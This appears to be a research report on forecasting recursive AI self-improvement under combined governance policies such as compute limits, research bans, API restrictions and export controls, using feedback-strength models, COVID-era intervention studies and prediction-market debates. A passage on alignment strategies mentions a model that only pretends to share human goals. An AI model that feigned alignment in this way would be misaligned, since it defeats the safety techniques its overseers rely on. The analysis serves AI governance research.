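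There is still a case for adopting both policies, since they slow different parts of takeoff. Suppose takeoff has an early and a late half, each lasting six months. The compute requirements stretch the early half to 24 months and the late half to 12, and the lag stretches them to 9 and 24. Even if the weaker policy in each half adds nothing, takeoff lasts 48 months under both, compared with 36 under the compute requirements alone and 33 under the lag alone. A forecast that applied a single slowdown factor to the whole of takeoff would leave out the extra 12 months.

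Companies could also weaken the compute requirements by using their services to customers to support research. An outside customer might use a model to produce training data and sell the data to the company, or the company might train its next model on customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would forbid both. If the rules allowed either, the 70% would still contribute to AI research, and the slowdown would be smaller than the forecasting model predicts.

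### How much compute algorithms need

All these estimates assume that researchers need a lot of compute to find better algorithms, but past discoveries suggest they may not. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he estimated the number of operations in the original experiments and the capacity of the hardware. A cap at the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have excluded only about half of the innovations, as would a cap at the capacity of eight H100 processors.

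The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight older processors. A quarter of the innovations needed hardly any operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics that researchers could check without training a whole model. Some of these needed a lot of hardware for a short time, so a cap on hardware might have stopped them even though a cap on total operations would not have.

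The count could mislead in either direction. Barnett included only the experiments in the published papers, and the researchers may have used far more compute on ideas that failed or on testing the successful ones at scale. The catalogue also omits the secret methods of closed laboratories and everything after pretraining. But researchers under a cap would have used their compute more carefully. The count also gives every innovation equal weight, so the excluded half could account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

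Among innovations that need a significant amount of compute, the amount a typical one requires is growing by about 2.5 times a year. If the trend continues until 2028, the median innovation will require about 10^24 operations, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about a thousand H100s. A compute cap that would have had little effect in the past might then exclude many innovations.

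*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It forecasts METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In their model, algorithms improve only through experiments, and the horizon depends on the product of algorithms and training compute. In the long run, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

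They applied this to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI then reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute keeps growing at its previous rate. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Including human researchers changes the results little. If the number of researchers keeps growing as before, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45%.

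The evidence for this model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested one of its predictions on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms with varying amounts of training compute. The horizon rose with compute roughly as predicted, though with some signs of diminishing returns. The model also assumes that the horizon has grown at a constant rate since 2019. But Tadepalli reports later METR figures that show it doubling every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days from 2019 to 2025.

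A more basic limitation for forecasts of RSI is that Whitfill and colleagues assume experiments are the only important constraint on algorithmic progress, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration through AI labour. Their model can estimate the effect of a compute limit under that assumption, but it can't provide evidence that limits on AI labour are unnecessary.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Barnett considers only the discovery of algorithms, while the horizon also depends on training compute. Drawing on Whitfill and colleagues, Tadepalli attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to algorithms and the rest to compute. Suppose a government stops the growth of training compute, and its limits on experiments also block half of algorithmic innovations, as in Barnett's catalogue, halving the rate of algorithmic progress. The horizon then grows at 23% of its old rate,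 a more than fourfold slowdown.

The policies they consider also differ. Barnett's caps apply to each researcher or developer, so thousands of small teams could continue to experiment in parallel, whereas Whitfill and colleagues consider a company's total compute. Their model indirectly includes failed experiments because it is based on OpenAI's total research compute. A cap on the size of each experiment should therefore have much less effect than a cap on the total compute for all experiments.

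### Limiting research as well as compute

Barnett concludes that governments would probably have to combine compute caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions, to control algorithmic progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that takes this combined approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility.

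The treaty would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the compute limits harder to verify. MIRI argues that AI improves through both larger training runs and better algorithms, so if governments limit only one, progress continues through the other. The number of operations needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fit under the 10^24 ceiling in a little over four years. A single discovery can also reduce the operations needed suddenly. The transformer was worth about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

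A simple calculation shows how much the pairing could matter. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms improve threefold a year, and RSI requires a thousandfold increase in their product.

| What the government stops | Years until RSI |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8 |
| Growth in training compute | 6.3 |
| Algorithmic research | 5.0 |
| Both | Never |

The compute limit alone delays RSI by 3.5 years and the research ban alone delays it by 2.2 years, but together they prevent it. A forecaster who applied any of the combination rules from the earlier sections to these delays would miss this, because no sum or product of finite delays is infinite.

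The calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate after compute stops growing. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, however, the rate of algorithmic progress gradually falls towards zero without growth in experiments. A strict enough compute limit would then achieve most of what the research ban is meant to achieve. But MIRI's ceiling applies to training runs, and much research needs less compute than it allows. All the experiments in the original transformer paper together used about 4 × 10^19 operations, 1/250 of the level at which monitoring would begin. If the next important discovery needs as little compute, only the research ban could stop it.

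The ban would be harder to verify than limits on chips, because chips are large, expensive and made in few factories, while ideas can spread in conversation. Scher and colleagues think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. The estimate includes only people, so if AI systems learn to do the same research, inspectors will also have to monitor how companies use the models they already have. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would require more invasive controls than the treaty contains.

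## From slower progress to a probability

A slowdown factor measures how much longer AI progress takes, but a forecast of RSI gives the probability that progress crosses a threshold. The threshold can be a feedback strength above which progress sustains itself, or a date by which RSI must arrive. Two policies that affect the underlying growth independently can still seem to interact in the forecast, because the change in probability depends on how close the forecaster already expects progress to come to the threshold.

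### Feedback strength and its critical value

Feedback strength is how much further improvement one unit of AI improvement produces. Cunningham and colleagues measure it with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its elasticities. If 1% better algorithms make AI 2% more capable, and 1% more capable AI finds improvements 0.4% faster, the loop's strength is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Better algorithms also affect how hard the next ones are to find, regardless of who is looking. This is a separate loop, so its elasticity is added to the total.

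Progress sustains itself if the total is above one, meaning that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency keeps rising even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. If the total is exactly one, growth is exponential, and if it is below one, growth gradually slows.

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product of three numbers, which again has a critical value of one:

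feedback strength = return to research effort × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms.

They set the return to research effort at about one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate how algorithms affect capability from Epoch AI's data, which suggest that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Almost nobody has measured how capability affects research effort, so they calculate how large that effect must be for progress to sustain itself, and find that each extra index point must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

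Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which works out to about 9% per point. On this estimate, feedback strength is near 0.6 and the loop is not self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they believe the return has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

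In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a similar condition for the "recursive reproduction number". This number is the gain in research productivity from a small improvement in AI, multiplied by the share of the gain that survives testing and reaches the next model, and divided by how much harder further progress becomes. If the gain is 3%, half of it survives, and progress becomes 1% harder, the number is 1.5, and improvements compound from one generation of models to the next. Burtsev doesn't estimate today's value, because existing data don't separate the three quantities.

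In his simplest model, extra compute or staff speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. So fast progress doesn't prove that the loop is self-sustaining, and the doubling that METR found at Anthropic is consistent with an estimate of 0.6 for that number. A loop that has just become self-sustaining may also look like ordinary progress for a while.

The same distinction applies to policies. A compute limit mainly slows research, so it belongs in a forecast with a deadline. A rule that keeps AI's work out of the next model, for example by denying researchers access to the newest system, lowers the reproduction number. Burtsev notes that compute can also strengthen the feedback, so the division isn't clean.

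### Crossing a threshold

Suppose RSI means self-sustaining acceleration, and a forecaster expects the loop to be much stronger at some future date than it is now. Her median for feedback strength at that date is 3. Her uncertainty is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of feedback strength follows a bell curve, and the standard deviation of that logarithm is 0.5. She therefore gives about a two-thirds chance that feedback strength is between 1.8 and 4.9. Each of two policies multiplies feedback strength by 0.7, whether or not the other is in force.

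| Policies in force | Median feedback strength | Probability that it exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 98.6% |
| One | 2.1 | 93.1% |
| Both | 1.47 | 78.0% |

To find each probability, the forecaster divides the logarithm of the median by 0.5, which gives the median's distance from the line in standard deviations. With neither policy, the centre of the bell curve is 2.20 standard deviations above the line, and each policy moves it 0.71 closer. The first policy lowers the probability by 5.5 percentage points because it moves only the thin tail of the curve across the line. The second moves a thicker part across and lowers the probability by another 15.1 points.

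Neither policy changes the other's effect on feedback strength, but forecasters could still report an interaction. Adding the reductions would put the probability under both policies at 87.6%, so a forecaster who works in percentage points would report synergy. One who multiplies the chances of avoiding RSI, as the noisy-OR rule does, would expect 66% and report redundancy.

A legislature might reject each policy when considering it alone but still want both together. If it thinks a policy is worth its cost only when it removes at least 10 points, neither policy qualifies alone, but together they remove 20.6 points, more than the 20 needed to justify both. The difference between adopting one policy and adopting both is greatest when the forecaster is certain of the feedback strength. If she knew it was 1.8, one policy would lower it to 1.26, which is not enough to prevent self-sustaining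 acceleration, while both would lower it to 0.88 and prevent it.

This method amounts to a fifth combination rule. The forecaster converts each probability into a distance from the line, adds the policies' movements, and converts the result back. She doesn't need to know feedback strength or its standard deviation. In the workshop's figures, the 90% for neither policy puts the curve 1.28 standard deviations above the line, the reconstructed 84.5% for API restrictions alone puts it at 1.02, and the 60% for both puts it at 0.25. API restrictions account for 0.27 of the total movement of 1.03, which leaves 0.76 for export controls. Export controls alone would therefore put the curve 0.52 standard deviations above the line, a probability of about 70%. If API restrictions alone give 67% instead, export controls alone give about 86%. Both results fall within the ranges from the other four rules.

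The workshop's forecasts were about scaffold improvement, but the method still applies if scaffold improvement happens whenever some uncertain quantity, such as a model's coding skill, is high enough. That quantity, or its logarithm, must also roughly follow a bell curve.

### Meeting a deadline

In a forecast with a deadline, the uncertain quantity is the arrival time. Suppose the median is 3 years from now, with a log standard deviation of 0.8, and each policy doubles the wait. A twofold slowdown is well within the range of earlier estimates for compute limits.

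| Deadline | Neither policy | One policy | Both policies | Both, if reductions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 74% | 41% | 14% | 8% |
| Year 6 | 81% | 50% | 19% | 19% |
| Year 15 | 98% | 87% | 61% | 77% |
| Year 30 | 99.8% | 98% | 87% | 96% |

The policies have the same effect in every row, but in percentage points they look redundant at year 5, independent at year 6 and strongly synergistic at year 15. The reductions add exactly when the deadline equals the median arrival time under one policy, which is six years here. If the deadline is earlier, the first policy has already removed much of the probability, so the second has less to remove. If it is later, RSI still has plenty of time to arrive under a single policy, so the first policy removes less probability than the second.

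Two forecasters who agree completely about what the policies do can therefore disagree about whether the policies interact, if one is forecasting RSI by 2031 and the other by 2041. The workshop's write-up gives no date for RSI, so even a complete four-cell table from it would have been hard to interpret.

The last two rows also show the difference between delay and prevention. Both policies together move the median arrival from year 3 to year 12, which could be very valuable if people use the time well. But RSI still arrives by year 30 in 87% of futures, and eventually in all of them. The 60-point drop in the probability of RSI by year 5, from 74% to 14%, is therefore mostly postponement.

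A policy that lowers feedback strength may also only delay self-sustaining acceleration, if the loop keeps getting stronger. Suppose feedback strength is 0.6 today and grows by 20% a year, so that it reaches the critical value in 2.8 years. A policy that multiplies it by 0.7 delays the crossing by about two years, and two such policies delay it by about four. The delays add, so the two policies don't interact when the forecaster measures their effect in years.

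AI can contribute to its own progress even when the feedback strength is below one. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, the reproduction number never reaches one, yet feedback brings superintelligence forward from year 96 to year 74. In other scenarios, the number rises above one and later falls back as further progress becomes harder. Cunningham and colleagues also expect such growth spurts, because AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others. For instance, if the low-level code that runs on AI chips is already 50% efficient, improving it can at most double its efficiency. A forecast of self-sustaining acceleration should therefore specify whether a brief spurt counts.

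### How far away the line is

The synergy in the threshold example depends on fairly confident beliefs with a median well above the critical value. Other inputs give very different results, even if each policy still multiplies feedback strength by 0.7.

| Median feedback strength | Log standard deviation | Neither policy | One policy | Both policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 15% | 4% | 0.7% |
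| 3 | 0.5 | 98.6% | 93.1% | 78.0% |
| 20 | 0.5 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 71% | 64% | 58% |

The top row uses a median close to Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate for today. One policy removes 11 of the 15 points, so a second can remove at most 4 more. A forecaster interested in the near future may therefore find one policy enough, while someone who expects much stronger feedback later would want both.

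With a median of 20, even the pair is useless, because it leaves feedback strength at about 10. Defending a weak policy by saying it will matter in a package is a mistake unless the whole package can plausibly reach the line.

In the bottom row, the forecaster is so unsure of feedback strength that the bell curve is nearly flat around the critical value. One policy removes 6.4 points and the other removes 6.8, so their reductions almost add. This row may be the most realistic, because no one knows much about how research effort responds to capability. A forecaster with very broad uncertainty has much less reason to expect a threshold to create synergy between the policies.

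The policies' effects are uncertain too. If 0.7 in the original example is the median for each policy, with an independent log standard deviation of 0.4, the probability falls to 88% under one policy and 70% under both, compared with 93% and 78% when the effects are certain. Uncertainty lowers the probability here because the policies are more likely than not to fall short of the line, so a surprisingly large effect changes the outcome more often than a surprisingly small one.

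### How epidemiologists multiply effects

These calculations are reliable only if policies multiply feedback strength. No government has tried enough AI policies to test this, but epidemiologists made the same assumption about measures against COVID-19 and had data from many countries. A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if this number is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

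*Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) covers 41 countries from January to May 2020. Its model multiplies a country's starting reproduction number, which averaged 3.3, by one factor for each measure in force. In the median estimates, closing schools and universities reduced the number by 38%, limiting gatherings to ten people by 42%, and closing high-risk businesses such as bars by 18%. With these reductions, the two strongest measures together would have left it at about 1.2, so the outbreak would have kept growing. All three would have brought it to 0.97. The individual estimates were uncertain, and the range for closing high-risk businesses ran from an 8% increase to a 40% reduction.

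When the number falls below one, an epidemic dies out, but AI systems keep their abilities and researchers go on improving them.

*How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) compared the multiplicative model with several others. In one alternative, each measure removes a fixed share of the original transmission, so the reductions add. For example, closing businesses might remove the 35% of infections that happen there, and closing schools a separate 25%. The additive and multiplicative models predicted cases and deaths similarly well in countries held back for testing. Across the models, closing schools and universities tended to rank among the most effective measures, and stay-at-home orders among the least effective.

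This is reassuring about which measures worked best, but less so about the effects of combining them. If two models fit the data about equally well, the data give little reason to prefer one when predicting the effect of a combination that no country has tried. With reductions of 35% and 25%, the additive model leaves 40% of transmission and the multiplicative model leaves 49%, a difference that could determine whether an outbreak grows.

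Other checks give mixed results. *Effect of specific non-pharmaceutical intervention policies on SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, a study of US counties, found that results from a model allowing complex interactions agreed with those from the simpler main model. But no county in the study had used a single measure alone for long, and many combinations never occurred. *The effectiveness of governmental nonpharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 at controlling seasonal influenza* found significant interactions, and one of the two largest was between mask rules and limits on gatherings.

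*Mechanics of pandemics* gives a reason to expect redundancy between measures. When schools close, some parents stay home with their children, so an order to work from home has less effect. The paper also gives examples of synergy, such as testing combined with isolation. It calls two measures redundant if their joint effect is less than the sum of their separate effects. This definition includes any two effective measures whose effects multiply.

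When effects do depend on context, the estimate for a measure is an average over the situations in which governments used it, as Sharma and colleagues prove for simplified versions of their models. Countries that ordered people to stay at home had nearly always adopted the other measures already. The 13% reduction that Brauner and colleagues report for such orders is therefore the effect of adding one to an already strict package, and it could be quite wrong for an order on its own. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 in Europe in 2020* warns that later measures may look weaker just because they came later. The workshop's 67% for API restrictions may have the same problem.

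The factors also changed over time. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann et al., 2021) found that closing schools and universities reduced transmission by only 7% in Europe's second wave, probably because safety measures had already made schools and universities less dangerous. Estimates from the first wave overpredicted the changes in the third wave by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points for estimates from the second wave. AI companies will adapt to restrictions too, so a factor of 0.7 that is right when a policy begins may be too optimistic a few years later.

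In the second-wave study, Sharma and colleagues expected little interaction between most measures because each affected a different area of social life. They made exceptions for broad measures such as curfews, which may have less effect when a government has already banned gatherings. But the additive model also assumes that measures affect different areas, so this doesn't by itself justify multiplying their effects.

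For AI, the structure of the feedback loops gives some guidance on how to combine the effects of policies. If policies weaken different links of the same loop, their effects multiply, because the loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. One policy might limit how much AI contributes to research, for example, while another limits how much algorithmic progress improves the next model. If the policies weaken separate loops, the reductions in strength add, because the total feedback is the sum of the loops' strengths.

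Burtsev describes separate loops of this kind among developers who learn from one another. Suppose two identical companies each have an internal feedback strength of 0.9, too low to sustain acceleration alone, and improvements that pass between them add another 0.9, for a total of 1.8. An access restriction that halves the internal feedback lowers the total to 1.35, and so does a ban on open release that halves the feedback between the companies. When both policies are in place, multiplying their effects gives a total of 1.01, just above the critical value, but the actual total is 0.9, below that value.

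## Policies adopted together and failing together

The growth models assume that both policies are adopted and work. In practice, a government might adopt both in the same month after a disaster, and its successor might repeal both. Forecasters therefore need to distinguish three kinds of dependence. Two policies are dependent in adoption if having one makes the other more or less likely. They are dependent in effect if one changes how much the other lowers the probability of RSI. They are dependent in failure if the same event can disable both. None of these implies the others. For example, two laws could always pass together even if they affected unrelated parts of AI research.

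### Why policies arrive together

The workshop's participants forecast a 7% chance that the United States would adopt API restrictions and a 5% chance that it would adopt both API restrictions and model export controls. These forecasts imply a 5/7, or 71%, chance of export controls if API restrictions were adopted. If adoption were independent, export controls would have the same 71% chance whether or not API restrictions passed. But the participants gave no hardware policy more than a 15% chance, so they evidently expected the two policies to be adopted together.

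Aldred reports that workshop participants kept returning to the idea of a "warning shot", an alarming event that lets politicians adopt policies they would previously have considered too extreme. Participants gave a 30% chance that the United States would restrict the compute allowed in training runs by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, and 10% if it didn't. Their broad definition of a moderate catastrophe included any disaster that led a head of state, cabinet member or similar official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. They gave such an event an 80% chance of happening by 2030.

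A common cause, such as a catastrophe, can lead to policies being adopted together even if legislators consider each one separately. Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening, and two policies each have a 30% chance of passing if it happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each policy then has a 20% chance of passing overall. Both pass in 9% of futures with a catastrophe and 1% of futures without one, which averages to 5%, compared with 4% if adoption were independent. If the first policy passes, the second policy's chance rises from 20% to 25%, because a catastrophe has probably happened.

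In this example, the second policy's chance can't exceed 30%, its chance when a catastrophe is certain. A warning shot of this strength therefore can't explain the workshop's 71%. The participants probably had a stronger link in mind, such as one law containing both policies or a government determined to slow AI by every available means.

One policy can lead to another. AI Futures Project argues that slowing AI development early would make it easier to slow it again, because it would set a precedent and give officials practice. It also thinks China might follow if the United States slowed down alone. But one policy can also replace another. In November 2026, the US government tightened its chip export controls and removed a control on AI model weights in the same rule.

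The adoption forecasts also give an overall probability of RSI. The workshop's figures are 60% with both policies and 90% otherwise, so the overall probability is

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 90% = 88.5%.

If a campaign raised the chance of joint adoption from 5% to 25%, and the policies caused the entire 30-point gap, the overall probability would fall by only six points, to 82.5%. The drop would be small because the government would still probably not adopt the policies.

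Correlated adoption changes the overall risk only if the policies' combined effect, in percentage points, differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose two policies each have a 20% chance of adoption, and the chance of RSI is 90% with neither policy and 60% with both.

| Probability of RSI under either policy alone | Overall risk if adoption is independent | Overall risk if the policies always arrive together |
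|---|---|---|
| 85% (synergy) | 87.2% | 84% |
| 75% (no interaction) | 84% | 84% |
| 65% (redundancy) | 80.8% | 84% |

If the policies strengthen each other, a legislature gets more from them by bundling them into one bill. If they are redundant, it does better to let them pass or fail separately, because at least one is then more likely to pass.

### Why the gap may not be an effect

The fall from 88.5% to 82.5% assumes that the policies cause the whole difference between 90% and 60%. A conditional forecast doesn't require this, because it compares futures in which the government adopts a policy with futures in which it doesn't, and those futures may differ in other ways.

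Suppose half of all futures contain a warning shot. Without the policy, the chance of RSI is 95% in those futures and 85% in the rest, because AI powerful enough to cause an alarming accident is also closer to improving itself. The government adopts the policy in 20% of futures with a warning shot and in 2% of the others. The policy reduces the chance of RSI by a relative 30%, from 95% to 66.5% in futures with a warning shot and from 85% to 59.5% in the others.

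Of 1,000 futures, 110 have the policy, and 100 of those 110 also have a warning shot. The probability of RSI given the policy is therefore 65.9%, close to the figure for warning-shot futures. Without the policy, warning shots are less common and the probability is 89.5%. Comparing these two probabilities suggests that the policy reduces the risk by about 26%. The true reduction is 30%, and the comparison understates it because governments adopt the policy mostly when the danger is high. If the true reduction were 5%, the policy would appear to have almost no effect.

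The bias can also run the other way. If the government adopted the policy in 2% of the futures with a warning shot and 20% of the others, the same comparison would show a reduction of about 34%. This could happen if cautious governments both adopt the policy and do other things that make RSI less likely.

The bias can also make two policies appear to interact when they don't. Suppose each policy cuts the risk by 30%, whether or not the other is in force, and the government decides on each separately, with the same 20% and 2% chances as before.

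| Policies in force | Probability of RSI if someone imposed the policies regardless of circumstances | Probability of RSI given that the government chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 89.0% |
| One | 63% | 65.7% |
| Both | 44.1% | 46.5% |
| Both, predicted by multiplying risk ratios | 44.1% | 48.6% |

In the last column, the two policies together do about two points better than the combination rule predicts, so a forecaster would report synergy. The difference comes from the mix of futures, because most futures with one policy already have a warning shot, so moving from one policy to two adds much less danger than moving from none to one.

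The workshop's 90% and 60% could be biased in either direction. The United States adopts both policies in only 5% of futures, so those futures are probably unusual in other respects. The participants may have pictured the policies imposed on an otherwise ordinary world, in which case the 30-point difference is their estimate of the policies' effect. If they instead thought mainly of futures with a warning shot, they may have believed that the policies help by more than 30 points.

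### Conditional prediction markets

Economists and bloggers have argued about the same problem in conditional prediction markets, where traders bet on what will happen if someone makes a particular decision and get their money back if nobody makes it. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using such markets to choose policies, a system he calls futarchy. A government could run one market on whether RSI will happen with a compute limit and another on whether it will happen without one, then choose the policy with the lower price.

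The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that prices in conditional prediction markets measure the conditional probability P(A|B), while a government needs P(A|do(B)), the probability of A if someone makes B happen. Suppose traders bet on nuclear war, conditional on President Trump ordering the US military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The price would reflect both the danger of the no-fly zone and what the order revealed about his mood, since a president willing to give it might take other risks too. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, which Dynomight credits with first making the point in full generality, compares this to confounding in epidemiology, where a common cause links two things that don't affect each other.

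The problem remains even when market prices determine the decision. Dynomight imagines two coins. The first lands heads 60% of the time. The second has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The coin with the higher price is flipped, bets on it pay a dollar for heads, and bets on the other coin are refunded. The first coin is the better choice, but traders should pay more for the second. If they discover that it always lands heads, its price rises, it is flipped and they win. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price falls and they get their money back.

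Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* reports that someone ran this as a real experiment, revealing the nature of the second coin a day before the market closed. Before the reveal, traders bid the second coin's price far above the first's, as Dynomight had predicted. Hanson accepts the result but thinks the problem arises only when new information appears after traders set a price and before someone makes the decision. Governments could avoid this by announcing exactly when they will decide and by letting people with inside information trade. If they don't know when they will decide, they could run a new market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options.

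Random decisions would also solve the problem. Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, suggests that officials could roll two dice and, if both came up one, flip a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Prices conditional on that roll would then measure the effect of the change. He considers the bias rare overall. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) presents a less optimistic view of using such markets for real decisions. It cites work by Othman and Sandholm showing that in some of these markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing the worse option to win. It also cites Yiling Chen's work on why the decision-maker may have to choose partly at random.

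Hanson's reply works for a decision that a board will make at a known time, but AI legislation is different. A forecast made in 2023 about a law that might pass by 2027 leaves years for warning shots and secret briefings to influence the decision, which is the order of events he tells governments to avoid. A legislature is also unlikely to decide at random whether to ban open models. Dynomight recommends treating conditional markets like observational statistics, as evidence to view sceptically, and that is probably the best way to use the workshop's forecasts too.

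### Policies that fail together

A policy can be adopted and still fail. Companies may evade it, there may be too few inspectors, or a court may suspend it. If two policies each fail 20% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 4% of the time.

Suppose each policy fails in 20 of 100 futures, and half of those failures come from a shared cause. The shared cause disables both policies in 10 futures. In the other 90, each policy fails independently in 10, or one time in nine, so both fail in about one more. The chance that both fail is therefore about 11%, nearly three times the 4% chance if all failures were independent.

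Whether this makes RSI more likely depends on how the policies work. The table uses an assumed 90% chance of RSI if the policies fail to slow it and 60% if they succeed.

| | Independent failures | Half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both policies fail | 4% | 11% |
| Both policies work | 64% | 71% |
| RSI, if either policy is enough | 61.2% | 63.3% |
| RSI, if both policies must work | 70.8% | 68.7% |

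Shared failures raise the probability of RSI if one policy is a backup for the other, but lower it if the government needs both, as when developers can switch between hosted and open models. In that case, failing in the same futures leaves more futures in which both policies work. The effects are only about two percentage points here because even working policies leave a 60% chance of RSI. If a single working policy could prevent RSI completely, shared failures would raise the probability of RSI from 3.6% to 10%.

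Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine the problem of shared failures for alignment techniques, methods of making AI systems behave safely. Many researchers hope to combine several imperfect techniques so that one works where another fails. With ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which is enough for safety, all ten fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so the combination is no safer than a single technique.

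Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capability or a model that only pretends to share human goals. Three techniques that require few resources had almost the same weaknesses. They train a model on human ratings, another AI's ratings, or a weaker supervisor's labels. Two other techniques shared only one weakness, which was that a model might generalise dangerously from its safety training. One has AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and the other changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.

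Dung and Mai emphasise that their comparison is exploratory. It gives no probabilities, so the number of weaknesses two techniques share does not show how often those weaknesses would matter. They leave governance out of their analysis, but they think it is a promising addition because it works so differently from the techniques they studied.

Forecasters can still use the method for policies by listing what would disable each one and looking for overlaps. Two of Dung and Mai's conditions apply almost directly. One is a sudden jump in capability, which could defeat both a compute limit and a ban on open release if it let small models below both thresholds improve themselves. The other is unwillingness to pay for safety. Access restrictions and compute limits both cost AI companies revenue, so a government worried about growth might drop them together.

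Policies may also fail together because the same agency runs them. The Commerce Department issued the June 2026 access order, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the chip controls. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" one of the models. A staff shortage or a change of priorities at the department could weaken both kinds of policy. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS described its November chip rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. An agency that didn't want a rule may not enforce it vigorously.

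A court could do the same by ruling that the 2018 export control law doesn't cover remote use. That could end both the November rule, which restricts renting chips in foreign data centres, and orders like the one in June. According to WilmerHale, the November rule appears to expand BIS's powers under the 2018 law. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service was not subject to its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the June order likewise treated remote use of a hosted model as an export that needed a licence.

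A ban on open release has a different legal weakness. Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech under the First Amendment. A ruling that they do could endanger a ban on publishing them but would hardly affect controls on chip sales. A government that wants one policy to back up another would therefore do better to pair the ban with chip controls than to pair the rental rule with an access order.

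A change of government has already caused a chip export control and a model export control to fail together. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which combined worldwide licensing for advanced chips with new controls on certain model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied countries. This is only one case, but it suggests that forecasters should be wary of assuming that policies dependent on the same administration will fail independently.

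### When an agreement collapses

In these examples, a failed policy leaves the world as it would have been without the policy, but a failed agreement to slow AI could leave the world worse prepared. AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement may leave a lot of compute that isn't being used to improve AI, which it calls "dry tinder". If the agreement dissolved, companies could use all of that compute at once, and progress could be very fast.

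Suppose RSI would take 18 months from today's models with today's research compute. An agreement stops the research for four years, but the supply of chips doubles every year and companies use the chips to serve customers. When the agreement collapses, the companies have 16 times as much compute to put into research. If the estimate that a tenfold cut in compute slows progress sixfold also applies to increases, research would go almost nine times as fast, and RSI would take about two months instead of 18.

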